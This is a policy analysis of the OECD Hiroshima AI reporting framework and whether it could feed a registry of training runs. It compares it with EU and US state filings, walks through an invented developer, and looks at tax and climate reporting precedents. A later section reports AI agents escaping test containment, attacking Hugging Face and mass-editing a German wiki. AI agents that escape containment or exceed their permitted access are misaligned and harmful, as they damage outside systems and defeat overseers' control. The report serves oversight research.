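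Kolt and colleagues noted that Biden's order demanded "information, reports, or records" without specifying their contents or form. Someone would have to write a common form even for a registry that took all its data from legal filings. Hersey reported that at the Paris summit, Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, wished policymakers luck in reconciling developers' answers to the various voluntary commitments. The Hiroshima framework interested her because it standardized some of the questions.

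A short list of facts drawn from existing laws, such as the EU's documentation form and New York's four incident fields, might serve a registry better than the Hiroshima framework's 31 questions about how a company manages risk. New York's act also contains a model for accepting one filing in place of another. DIGIT can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows this rule only has to send the state a copy of each report. The clause covers only federal rules, so the legislature would have to extend it before an international form could qualify.

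Companies would then use the Hiroshima form only as they do now, to describe publicly how they organise testing, security and governance. New York's act may make those descriptions more reliable, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and the ban does not seem to be limited to official filings. From January 2027, a large developer that misdescribed its safeguards against catastrophic risk in a Hiroshima report could apparently face a penalty in New York.

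## Do the form's questions match what a registry needs?

A Hiroshima report describes an organisation, while a legal filing usually describes a model and an entry in a registry of training runs would describe a single run. The OECD could not remove this difference by rewriting the questions, even though all three cover testing, safeguards, security and incidents.

### Companies, models and training runs

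The form's wording is easy to change, and the OECD reworked much of it in little over a year. But the form also takes one answer for everything a company does, while a registry with an entry for each model would need an answer for each model. Suppose a company has four models and hires outside testers only for the most capable one. It can accurately tick "Independent third-party red teaming" in question 2, but the registry would need one yes and three noes. The company could explain the exception in a free-text box, but only if it thought to do so.

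Officials can turn detailed records into general ones, but they can't do the opposite. For example, they could not reconstruct a company's four model filings from its company-wide report, however carefully the company had written it.

Several reports can also involve the same model. The developer may file a report, and so may a firm that builds an application on the model and a third firm that uses the application. Counting models from Hiroshima reports would therefore count some more than once and miss others.

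Legal filings are closer to what a registry needs, but a model is not the same as a training run. A developer may make one model through a long initial run and several later runs that adjust its behaviour. New York therefore counts the computing used in later fine-tuning toward a model's total. A developer may also use one large model to produce several smaller ones. Some runs fail or produce a model that the company never releases. A registry of training runs would ideally include these runs, but they may leave no release documents.

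The best time to report also depends on whether the report covers a company, a model or a training run. A company can describe its general practices once a year with little loss of information. Developers publish most model documents at release. A record of a training run is most useful when the run begins, because a government that learns about the run only after it ends can no longer ask for safeguards during training.

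Some of the information in a registry can apply to a whole company, though. If a company keeps all its model weights in the same secure environment, one description of that environment serves for every entry. The same is true of the people who approve releases. Under the EU Code of Practice, each provider already writes one safety framework for the company and a separate Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The Hiroshima form resembles the framework but has no equivalent of the Model Report.

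### What the CeSIA crosswalk found

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, made a crosswalk, a table that matches the questions in version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework with the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice. *Bridging frameworks*, a September post on the OECD's blog by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that 80% of the Hiroshima questions refer to matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of these have "strong or partial alignment" with the rules. The post notes that its views are not official OECD positions.

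The 58% applies only to the 80% of questions that touch on a subject the EU rules cover, so about 46% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58) align strongly or partly with those rules. Another 34% or so touch on a subject the rules cover without aligning, and the remaining 20% have no EU counterpart. In a form of 31 questions, that would be roughly 14, 11 and 6.

The percentages fit 24 questions out of 30, with 14 of the 24 aligned, and the OECD marks 30 questions for model developers. These counts are only a guess and may be slightly off, since CeSIA may also have counted the follow-up questions.

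Readers who see only the 80% figure could easily mistake it for the share of the form that a company could fill in from its EU paperwork. Even the 46% figure includes partial matches as well as strong ones, so the share of strong matches could be much lower. CeSIA does not appear to have published the full question-by-question table, so its grading of each match is hard to check.

The texts show how much could depend on the grading. Some of the form's questions come close to the EU rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the code, software that collects training data from the web must recognise and follow the signals site owners use to reserve their rights, including robots.txt, a file that sets out what automated visitors may collect. In question 9A of the OECD's form, an organisation can tick that it has policies or practices to respect such signals. A company that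 follows the code could tick this box, as well as the box in question 9B for giving rights holders a contact point, which the code also requires.

Other questions cover the same subjects as the EU rules but require much less from the company. For example, providers that follow the code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached. They must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. A company with such tiers could answer question 1A of the Hiroshima form, on when a severe risk becomes unreasonable, in a few minutes, but a company could also answer it well without any formal thresholds. Somebody making a crosswalk might reasonably call this a partial match.

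The questions without a counterpart probably include question 20, on publishing statistics about how people use AI, and question 31, on projects with public benefits, neither of which would matter to a registry.

### Why the match works better in one direction

The crosswalk helps companies that already comply with the EU rules. Ségerie and Salter argue that such a company can reuse much of the same evidence in a Hiroshima report, and the copyright and threshold examples support this. The company would also be less likely to contradict itself across the two documents.

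Reusing EU evidence would probably save little time, however. Even if it answered 46% of the questions and every question took equally long, a company would save less than two of the three to four hours that the OECD estimated for the pilot form. Preparing the EU documents takes much more work, so a company would save far more time if a Hiroshima report could replace part of them.

The crosswalk is little help in judging how much of an EU filing a Hiroshima report could supply, because CeSIA started from the Hiroshima questions and looked for each subject in the EU rules. Even if the EU rules cover most of those subjects, the Hiroshima questions may cover only a small part of what the EU requires. To find out, someone would have to start with each item in the EU filing and look for a Hiroshima answer that provides it.

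Much of what the code requires would have no specific question in the Hiroshima form. Providers must run lighter evaluations at set points, which they can define by the amount of computing used in training. They must estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of a model, including versions with minimal safety restrictions, unless an equally safe model is available. A Hiroshima filer could mention any of these in free text.

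*Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) shows why it is worth checking links from both sides. Fabiano mapped the links between the AI Act and the legal instruments around it, 14 instruments in all. He then rebuilt each link starting from the other instrument to see whether it still held. The checks found six references to the wrong article, three inaccurate descriptions of the legal relationship, and two published descriptions of the same relationship that disagreed.

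Those errors arose between legal texts, whose definitions lawyers write with some care. Errors seem at least as likely when one side is a questionnaire with boxes such as "Other (please specify)". Fabiano's result comes from one set of instruments, and he acknowledges that it is difficult for others to reproduce because access to his original inputs is limited. But regardless of his numbers, a link from one document to another doesn't establish how it could be used in the opposite direction.

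An earlier study by Stelling and colleagues started from the EU side, but it compared the code's third draft with companies' own documents rather than with the Hiroshima form, so it can't fill the gap. A crosswalk that began with the EU's Model Documentation Form and Model Report would take fairly little work, and it would be more useful to anyone designing a registry than CeSIA's percentages.

### A worked registry record

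An invented company, Larkmoor, can serve the same purpose on a small scale. It is in California, has annual revenue above $500 million and one large model, and follows the EU Code of Practice.

On 11 January 2027 Larkmoor starts the training run in a data centre in Texas. The run lasts 100 days and uses 3 × 10^26 computing operations. Staff begin to use the model inside the company in May, and Larkmoor releases it in Europe and the United States on 1 July. In August the model, working as an agent, knocks a regional electricity company's control software offline for a few hours. Nobody is hurt. Larkmoor files a Hiroshima report in September.

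An official now tries to fill in a registry record with 10 fields, using each set of documents in turn. In the table, "Full" means the official could copy the information straight into the record. "Partial" means the documents contain something relevant, but it covers the whole company, is only a summary, or would need interpretation. "Absent" means Larkmoor does not have to provide the information, though it might volunteer it.

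| Registry field | Hiroshima report | EU filings | California filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Full | Full |
| Model identifier | Absent | Full: name and version | Full: name in the public report |
| Start date of training | Absent | Partial: date of the notice to the Commission | Absent |
| Compute | Absent | Full, if the AI Office requests the form | Absent |
| Location of training | Absent | Absent | Absent |
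| Evaluations | Partial: kinds of test the company uses | Full: Model Report | Partial: public summary |
| Safeguards | Partial: company-wide practices | Full: Model Report | Partial: mostly company-wide framework |
| Security level | Partial: list of measures | Partial: measures, but no common scale | Partial: company-wide framework |
| Incidents | Absent | Full: incident report | Partial: narrow definition, no model name |
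| Responsible contact | Partial: roles, no named person | Full: contact details and allocation of duties | Partial: a public channel |

The Hiroshima report fills one field completely and four partly, and leaves five empty. The EU filings fill seven completely and two partly, and leave one empty. The California filings fill two completely and five partly, and leave three empty.

This example favors the Hiroshima form because Larkmoor has only one large model. The form's statements about the company mostly describe that model, so an official could probably guess which tests and safeguards apply to it. If Larkmoor trained a second model in 2028, the four partial answers would become harder to use, while for the legal filings Larkmoor would submit another set of documents.

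#### The start date

European law comes close to supplying the start date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a thirtieth of Larkmoor's run. At a steady pace, the company would pass that threshold after a little over three days, on 14 January. It would then have two weeks, until 28 January, to notify the Commission, with 12 weeks of training still to go. Larkmoor would surely know in advance that a run this large would pass the threshold, in which case the notice would be due earlier.

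The Commission would therefore know about the run while it was under way, but would have to work out the start date from the notice. This assumes Larkmoor intends to sell the model in Europe. If the company kept the model for its own use or for American customers, the European column could be nearly empty.

#### Compute and location

The official could infer from a filing under California's SB 53 that the training run used more than 10^26 operations, because the law applies to models above that threshold. The record would still lack the actual figure, and governments tracking how fast training runs are growing would need to know whether a run used 10^26 or 3 × 10^26 operations.

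No column gives the data centre's location. Existing filings mostly help authorities and the public judge a model, and a data centre's address adds little to that. But an inspector checking an agreement on training runs would need it, and Kolt and colleagues included it in their proposal for reporting to governments. A common format that collected only what companies already file would omit the location.

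#### Evaluations, safeguards and security

The European Model Report covers the tests Larkmoor ran on the specific model and what it did about the risks it found. In California, the public would get a summary. In the Hiroshima report, Larkmoor would tick which kinds of test it carries out and could link to its system card. An official could find good information there, but the registry's source would then be the system card, and the Hiroshima report would only be a way of finding it.

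None of the documents gives a security level that an official could compare across companies. Larkmoor could describe its encryption, staff vetting and access controls in all of them, but the official would still have to judge whether these would stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The Hiroshima form does fairly well compared with the others because it gives every filer the same lists of security measures, though a ticked measure can be strong at one company and weak at another.

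#### Incidents

The August event would probably count as a serious incident in Europe because it affected critical infrastructure, and Larkmoor would have two days to report it. California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower and depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk. Since nobody was hurt, the event would probably fall outside it.

Even a California report might not name the model, because the state requires the same four items as New York and the model's name is not one of them. This hardly matters for the registry if Larkmoor has only one large model, but if it has several, the official would have to identify the model from the description or call the company.

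In the Hiroshima report, Larkmoor would explain how it handles incidents in general and would not have to mention the one in August.

#### The responsible contact

The Hiroshima form and the EU rules are probably closest on accountability for AI risk. In question 21A, a company describes which roles or bodies have final accountability for decisions about AI risk. The EU code has a similar but more exact requirement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must define and allocate four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its safety framework. The study concentrates on this measure because it most needs clarification, so even a legal requirement has left companies unsure what to write.

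A description of roles would not help an official who needed to reach Larkmoor on the night of the August incident. The EU code separately requires providers to publish contact details that the AI Office and companies building on their models can use. California requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, which could be a web form. New York's registration, with its three contacts, would be better than either for this purpose.

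### What a model-level module would contain

The obvious remedy is to keep the Hiroshima form and add a separate set of questions that a developer would complete for each model or training run. Nobody appears to have drafted these questions, but the Larkmoor record shows most of what they would need to include.

The module would first need a rule on which training runs to include, because the Hiroshima framework has no compute threshold. It could use the EU's figure of 10^25 operations or the American states' 10^26. The lower figure would capture more models, but officials could not use American filings to fill in entries for models between the two thresholds. Larkmoor would have passed the higher threshold about 33 days into its run. A rule based on planned compute would avoid that delay, because developers decide how much compute to buy well before they start training.

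For each run, the module would then need at least the following:

- an identifier that the registry issues before training starts and that stays the same if the company renames the model, with a link to any earlier model on which the run builds
- the start date and the expected end date, followed by the dates of first internal use and release
- the compute planned and the compute actually used, with a rule on whether later fine-tuning counts
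- the data centres used and the companies that operate them
- each important evaluation, with its date, the version tested, who ran it and the result
- the safeguards on this model, especially where they differ from the company's usual practice
- the level of security, on a scale that every filer uses
- any incidents, each linked to the model's identifier
- a named person whom officials can reach at any time, and a deputy.

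The identifier matters most, because without it an official could not tell whether a notice in January, a system card in July and an incident report in August concerned the same model. A product name would not be enough, since companies commonly use one name during development and another at launch.

Developers would also have to update the module as events occurred, so a yearly deadline would be useless. Larkmoor would have made an entry before 11 January and updated it at the end of training, at first internal use, at release and after the August incident. That would have been five submissions in a year in which it sent the OECD one Hiroshima report.

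The existing form would still be useful. Larkmoor could describe its governance, security organisation and incident-handling procedure once a year in the Hiroshima report, and each module entry could refer to that description. A company with six models would then not have to write the same account six times. The EU makes the same division between a safety framework and a Model Report.

The module's designers could also start from the EU's Model Documentation Form for questions on compute, model names and training methods. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues that Europe should make its evaluations, documentation and incident reports clear enough for regulators elsewhere to use. He reasons that if one package of documents costs less than a separate one for each jurisdiction, companies will adopt it even if other governments don't copy EU law. He adds that this works best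 in countries that import AI, because those with ambitions to build it may prefer their own rules even at a higher cost. A registry would depend on the countries with those ambitions, where the incentive is weakest.

The OECD already has a separate common reporting framework for incidents. Christoph notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting is meant to align with it. The OECD could use that format for the incident part of the module without changing the Hiroshima form's questions about incident policy.

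### Would it still be the Hiroshima form?

The main objection to a module is that it would work against the form's purpose. The OECD designed version 2.0 largely to bring in smaller firms, and a long technical section would make that harder. The section would apply to only the handful of organisations filing in 2026 that train models needing a registry entry.

The OECD could fairly easily spare small firms the extra work. Version 2.0 already sorts questions by role, and a web form can hide a section from any organisation that doesn't train a model above the threshold, such as a retailer or a preparatory school.

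The change would be much greater for the developers who did see the module. They now send a yearly public account of their practices and leave out anything confidential. With the module, they would report specific events as they occurred, including where they were training an unreleased model. No company would want that published, and some governments would object on security grounds. The OECD would have to keep part of the record secret and decide which governments could see it.

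Adding the module could also make the existing answers less informative, because companies would probably write more guardedly throughout the form if governments used part of it to check compliance with an agreement.

A separate form with its own rules, linked to the Hiroshima report only by the company's name, would avoid most of these problems. Larkmoor would file both, and readers of the public report would notice no difference. But a separate form weakens the argument for using the Hiroshima framework, which is that its form already exists. The only field of the record that Larkmoor's report filled completely was the company's name. Somebody would still have to write the rest of the form and get governments to agree on it, whichever organisation published the result.

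## Can the reports be compared and checked?

Even if governments used the Hiroshima form only for what it does best, describing how a whole company manages risk, they would still have to compare companies' answers and would want to know whether those answers were true. The January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues is the fullest evidence on comparison. The most useful evidence on truth is what came out in 2026 about failures at OpenAI, which can be compared with the report the company filed in 2025.

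### How the Brookings study worked

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025 and collected 110 survey responses. They also interviewed people who had helped to design the framework, people from civil society, and staff at major developers and deployers. They approached people who barely knew the framework and organisations that knew it but had not taken part, whereas the OECD and the University of Tokyo researchers had learned mostly from organisations that filed.

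The study's reading of the reports is stronger than its survey, because the reports are public and anyone can repeat the reading. The survey recruited whoever was easy to reach through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness across the AI industry is probably lower, because people on such mailing lists are more likely than most to have heard of the framework.

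The study has some ties to the organisations it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, give unrestricted donations to Brookings. Joshua Meltzer, one of the 10 authors, worked at Brookings when he contributed but had a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. Another, Karen Kornbluh, is a former US ambassador to the OECD. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings, and the findings about large developers are unflattering. If the ties had any effect, they more likely affected the recommendations, which ask companies to disclose audits but do not ask anyone to carry them out.

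### Why the first reports were hard to compare

Of the 24 organisations, 13 described practices across the whole company, 10 combined company-wide policies with details of particular models, and one wrote mostly about models. Two of these reports picked at random would have the same scope about 45% of the time. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the other 10 mixed the two or did something else. Hersey, writing about the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, said they varied widely partly because the form lacked structure.

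About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. The linked pages can change, as with Anthropic's report. Roughly a third referred readers to earlier answers in the same report, which did not always help. For example, OpenAI answered the question about joint research into AI safety by referring readers to its answer on labelling AI-generated content, which covers watermarks, content credentials and a fund for AI education.

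Larger firms linked to other documents more often because they had published more, while small organisations tended to answer in the report itself. Bogen and colleagues concluded that the companies under the most public scrutiny may "paradoxically" give the least detail, even though they have the staff to give more. Some developers of large models wrote at length about their frameworks but stayed vague about how these work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that referred readers elsewhere.

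This finding rests on only a handful of companies, and Microsoft, which gets as much scrutiny as most, filed the longest report. A thin Hiroshima report also doesn't mean that a company is secretive, since OpenAI publishes system cards with test results that few small firms could match. Still, the finding shows that a government relying on the Hiroshima reports alone would learn least about some of the companies it cares about most.

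### General answers and missing results

Many answers were too general to compare, even when two companies had addressed the same topic. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions. Those in version 1 often took the form "Does your organization do X?", and a company could simply reply that it did. On privacy, for example, companies wrote that they had policies but gave little detail about measures such as obscuring personal information in training data.

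Most organisations also described their governance without separating what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. If one report mentions a review board and another doesn't, it may be that neither organisation has one yet and the first is only planning it.

Organisations' reports described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave measurements such as error rates or benchmark results. OpenAI was more specific than most, but even its numbers described how much testing was done, not the results. It wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, had tested GPT-4o before launch. Its answer links to the system card, which contains their findings.

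Companies may not all want the reports to be easier to compare and check. A company with strong practices gains little reputation from a report that outsiders cannot tell apart from a weaker competitor's, so it has a reason to support a stricter form, while a company with gaps in its practices has a reason to resist one. Bogen and colleagues noted both incentives but did not try to establish which was stronger among the companies that filed reports.

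### What version 2.0 took up

The OECD launched version 2.0 four months after the study. The table sets the study's main recommendations on comparing and checking reports against the new form and the OECD's website at the end of November 2026.

| Recommendation | Taken up? |
|---|---|
| Different guidance for developers and deployers | Yes. Filers choose roles, though most questions apply to all of them |
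| A mix of structured and open questions | Yes |
| More quantitative measurements | Barely. Filers can name the metrics they use but need not give results |
| Separate existing measures from planned ones | In places, such as a "Not currently implemented" box for agent controls |
| Let readers filter reports by type of organisation, size and topic | No. They can browse by keyword, country and reporting period |
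| Show what outside auditors reviewed, who they were and what they found | No |
| Tie updates to major incidents or jumps in capability | No. The OECD invites annual updates |

The OECD mostly adopted the recommendations that make the form easier to fill in, which fits its aim of attracting smaller firms. It left out the ones a registry would need most, especially those on results, audits and updates after incidents.

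Bogen and colleagues had also advised keeping a stable core of questions so that readers could follow trends. The revision has made it harder to compare the first two years. Someone who wants to know whether Microsoft's testing improved between 2025 and 2026 has to compare an essay with ticked boxes and shorter notes. This problem will not recur if the OECD now leaves most of the form unchanged.

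### What a tick tells a reader

Tick-boxes let readers count how many organisations claim a practice, as the OECD has done for AI agents. They also make omissions easier to interpret. In its 2025 answer on secure testing, OpenAI did not mention limits on outbound internet access, so readers could not tell whether it had no such limits or had just left them out. Version 2.0 includes these limits in its list, so an empty box is weak evidence that a company doesn't use them. The company may also have left the box blank because the measure applies to only some of its tests, or because it would rather not tell attackers.

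However, a tick removes the qualifications a company might put in a sentence. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it conducted "certain types of testing" in secure environments, which implies that other tests took place elsewhere. A tick beside "network isolation" would omit that qualification, because a company that isolated one test last year and a company that isolates every test could both tick the box truthfully. The follow-up questions leave room to explain the difference, but companies can answer them as vaguely as they answered Version 1.

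A reporting format cannot show whether a company's practices work, so someone outside the company has to judge them. One approach is to score the company's documents against fixed criteria, as in the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The first criterion is how a developer acquires its data. OpenAI's documentation for its o3 and o4-mini models mentions public information, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers, and this disclosure scored zero. If a company put the same sentence in a Hiroshima report, OECD staff would treat the question as answered and publish the answer.

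Scores of this kind would make the reports much easier to compare, but they would also bring back the ranking that participants at the Tokyo meeting opposed. They measure only how much a company discloses, so a company could score well by fully describing a weak safeguard.

### Who could check the answers

The OECD checks only that a report is complete and comes from an eligible organisation. It has sensible reasons to stop there. Its staff have no right to inspect a company's systems, and if they approved a report on the paperwork alone, customers might take that as a certificate, which could be worse than no approval.

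An outside auditor could most easily confirm that a policy exists and that staff follow it, by reading records and interviewing people. Testing whether a safeguard works is harder, because someone has to attack it. Testing the containment of AI agents means letting a capable model try to get out, and few outside firms have the skills or access to do that.

Several new arrangements would have auditors examine frontier developers. Illinois' law takes effect at the start of 2027, with independent audits from 2028. California's registry of auditors could help officials learn who does this work. In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have external auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, but it includes Meta and xAI, which have not filed Hiroshima reports.

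These audits would not automatically make Hiroshima reports more reliable. They would probably cover a company's safety framework or internal controls, while the Hiroshima answers might describe something broader. The OECD would also need to give companies a place to attach the results. One extra question, along the lines Bogen and colleagues recommended, would be enough to start with. It would add no work for small firms that have never had an audit, since they could answer "none".

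Such a question would at least make existing claims more informative. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that an independent third party audited its security measures at least once a year, and that its incident records served as evidence for two common security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It did not name the auditor or report any findings. A reader could reasonably have taken this as a sign of strong security, and it may have been one by the usual standards of corporate IT.

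### OpenAI's 2025 report and the events of 2026

In its April 2025 report, OpenAI said it tested in secure environments mainly when a model had not yet reached a wider audience, when the data were sensitive, or when a red-team exercise needed a controlled setting to prevent leaks. It said these environments restricted access to approved users and had audit logs and security monitoring. Elsewhere, it listed network isolation among its six measures for securing AI infrastructure and said it monitored advanced agents in real time to "track and enforce safe behavior".

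Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main driver was a research model intended only for internal use.

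The 2025 answers may have been accurate, since they described OpenAI's practice at the time and the company may have changed its testing since. The tests did take place behind isolation controls, much as the report would lead a reader to expect, but the controls failed. The 2025 answer described restricted access and audit logs, which mainly protect a test from people who should not see it, and did not discuss a model that tries to escape the test environment.

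A public form can't collect the details that would have been most useful as a warning. OpenAI could have reported that its test environments shared infrastructure with other systems, and that this was a possible route out. But a company that knew of such a weakness would fix it before publishing it, and the OECD now tells organisations to keep sensitive information out of their reports.

The report's account of incident handling fared worse. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it logged and tracked "significant reported incidents", investigated them, reviewed their root causes and recorded lessons learned. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, OpenAI teams failed to raise the alarm when misaligned agent activity, meaning behaviour at odds with what the company intended, came to light in late May 2026. This was around the time the OECD launched version 2.0 and more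 than a month before the attack. A company can have a good procedure for reported incidents and still miss the ones that nobody reports. Whether staff report incidents depends on training, workload and how managers react, and the form's questions cover little of this beyond training.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that, when appropriate, it shared information about AI incidents by contacting those affected, making legal disclosures and posting publicly about incidents "with broader impact, such as major system updates or safety concerns". On 5 September 2026 the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day before, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had published a report on the episode. They had found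 about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

Many readers would call that a safety concern. OpenAI could reply that its 2025 answer promised disclosure only when appropriate, and that it had to weigh openness against security and confidentiality. Both readings fit the text. Answers this loose seriously weaken the OECD's rule that it may delist an organisation for acting out of line with its report, because they are almost impossible to contradict. After the episode became public, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. If the framework sets out which events the company will disclose and how quickly, outsiders will be able to tell when it breaks that commitment, which they could not do with the Hiroshima answer.

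OpenAI is a convenient example because it wrote enough in 2025 to compare with later events. Agents made by Anthropic also escaped controlled environments during security tests, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). But Anthropic had answered the question on secure testing by referring to a section of its website called "Security During External Testing", so its Hiroshima report alone contains nothing to compare with what happened. A company that writes more exposes itself to more criticism of this kind, so a government that wanted detailed answers would have to make sure that short ones were not the safer choice.

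### What outside reviewers added

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They published their own reports on 26 August, the same day as the company's. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. No version of the Hiroshima form would have produced that number. Investigators needed records of what the agents did to get it, and companies rarely publish such records because they are sensitive.

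But the reviewers' remit covered only the week from 7 to 13 July, as Forlini also noted. The activity that OpenAI's teams failed to escalate dated from late May, about six weeks earlier, so the public depends on the company's own account of it. An honest auditor can still miss the most important period if the client sets the scope, so a registry that recorded audits would need to record their scope as well as their results. Government inspectors with legal powers could choose their own period, though they would need technical staff who are hard to hire.

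The OECD already runs a separate public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, that could serve as an easier check on the reports. Its entry on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. The OECD's page listing the Hiroshima reports gives each filer's name, country, reporting period and publication date, but no incidents. If the OECD linked the reports to the monitor, anyone opening a company's report could see which incidents the monitor had recorded since the company filed. The monitor seems to work from news articles, though, so it could not have picked up the posts on the German wiki until somebody outside OpenAI had found them.

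## How other reporting forms became official, or failed to

No regulator yet accepts a Hiroshima report in place of a legal filing, and three earlier reporting forms show how that might or might not change. Large multinationals now use one OECD template to report to tax authorities in most of the world. Voluntary recommendations on climate risk became a reporting standard that governments write into their own rules. States have exchanged forms under the Biological Weapons Convention for almost 40 years, but the forms are still unverified.

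### Country-by-country tax reports

A multinational company can cut its tax bill by recording profits in low-tax countries, and a tax authority that sees only the local subsidiary's accounts may not notice. In 2013 the G8 (the G7 and Russia) called on the OECD to develop a common template for large multinationals to report to tax authorities. Tax Research UK's *OECD fails to deliver country-by-country reporting as required by the G8* (2015), a campaigner's blog post, quotes the G8's request. The form was mandatory for companies from the start. Governments ordered it for official use, and the OECD's job was to make it the same everywhere.

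The OECD published its country-by-country reporting template in September 2014 and added a model law for countries to copy in its *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015). The model law applies to groups with revenue of at least €750 million in the previous year. The parent company files one report a year with its home tax authority. For each country where the group operates, the report gives the group's revenue, pre-tax profit, tax paid, tax owed for the year, capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees and value of physical assets. It also lists each company in the group, with its tax residence and main business. The report must be "identical" in form to the OECD template, so a country that copies the model law cannot add its own questions.

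The home authority then automatically sends the report to the other countries where the group has a company or a taxable branch. A French group with subsidiaries in Japan and Brazil would file once, in France, and the Japanese and Brazilian authorities would each receive a copy. The authorities exchange reports under the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement and use a common XML format so that software in one country can read a file from another.

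The model law also lets a country require a group's local subsidiary to file the report there if the parent has no duty to file at home, or if the home authority persistently fails to pass reports on. A company therefore gains little by having its headquarters in a country that does not take part.

Tax authorities accept limits in return. They may use the reports for statistics and to decide which companies to examine more closely, but they may not change a company's tax bill based on a report alone. An authority that does so must withdraw the change if the other country objects. It may, however, use the report as a starting point for an audit and adjust the bill based on what the audit finds. Each authority must also complete a long questionnaire to show that it can keep the reports confidential, and the others can suspend exchange with one that breaks the rules.

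A similar restriction on use might help preserve candour in AI reports, since filers in Tokyo feared that governments or rating bodies would hold honest answers against them. Under a rule like the tax one, a regulator could treat an admission of weakness as a reason to ask questions but not as sufficient proof of a violation. The comparison is limited, because the tax template consists of numbers rather than admissions, and companies have to file it whether or not they like the rule.

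The first exchanges took place in June 2018, five years after the G8's request. By September 2025, more than 120 jurisdictions had a law requiring the reports, and more than 4,900 exchange relationships between pairs of jurisdictions were in place, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025). The OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2026) lists 115 signatories at the end of May 2026, including China and Russia. After Burkina Faso and Dominica signed in June, there were 118, according to Orbitax's *Burkina Faso and Dominica Sign Multilateral Agreement on Exchange of CbC Reports*.

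The United States has not signed the multilateral agreement for exchanging country-by-country reports. It exchanges them through its own agreements, which were in operation with 53 countries in July 2026, according to Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Reviews CbC Report Exchange Status with No Changes*. For AI, this shows that a shared form can work without a single treaty that every country joins.

The OECD owns the template for country-by-country reporting, and tax authorities hold the reports. The OECD's annual peer reviews check each government's filing law, its exchange of reports, and its confidentiality and use of the data. The ninth covered 142 jurisdictions (the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026)). In the 2025 review, 89 jurisdictions had sufficient safeguards on how they use the reports, according to IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance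 for 2025*, well below the number with a filing law.

Companies still make mistakes in country-by-country tax reports, even though they have only eight figures to report and a legal duty to report them. Regfollower, a tax news site, describes an OECD list of 28 errors that tax administrations kept finding, along with problems in the XML files. The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes* explains that administrations now have a second standard format for telling each other about errors in the reports they receive. The questions in a Hiroshima report are far vaguer, and nobody is responsible for sending faulty reports back.

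*PCbCR and the Global South* (2024), from the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for public reporting, argues that confidential exchange shuts out many countries in the Global South. The model law may be part of the reason. If a multinational's parent company files in its home country, a country with no tax treaty or information agreement with that home country neither receives the report nor has grounds to demand one locally.

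### Climate disclosure

Climate reporting is closer to the Hiroshima framework because it began with voluntary, public reporting by companies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, and companies could follow as many as they liked.

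Companies declared support for the TCFD's recommendations much more readily than they reported against them. By October 2023, 97 of the world's 100 largest companies had declared support, according to Accounting Today's *As TCFD winds down, more companies are making climate disclosures*. But the FSB's *2023 TCFD Status Report* (2023) found that only 4% of the companies it reviewed had made all 11 disclosures for the 2022 financial year. The share making at least five had risen from 18% to 58% in two years. The average company made 5.3 of the 11, up from 3.2, according to Manifest's *TCFD Climate Disclosures* (2023).

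Companies were four times more likely to put climate disclosures in sustainability and annual reports than in financial filings, according to ESG Today's *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks*. Asset managers and asset owners said their biggest problem in their own climate reporting was insufficient information from companies.

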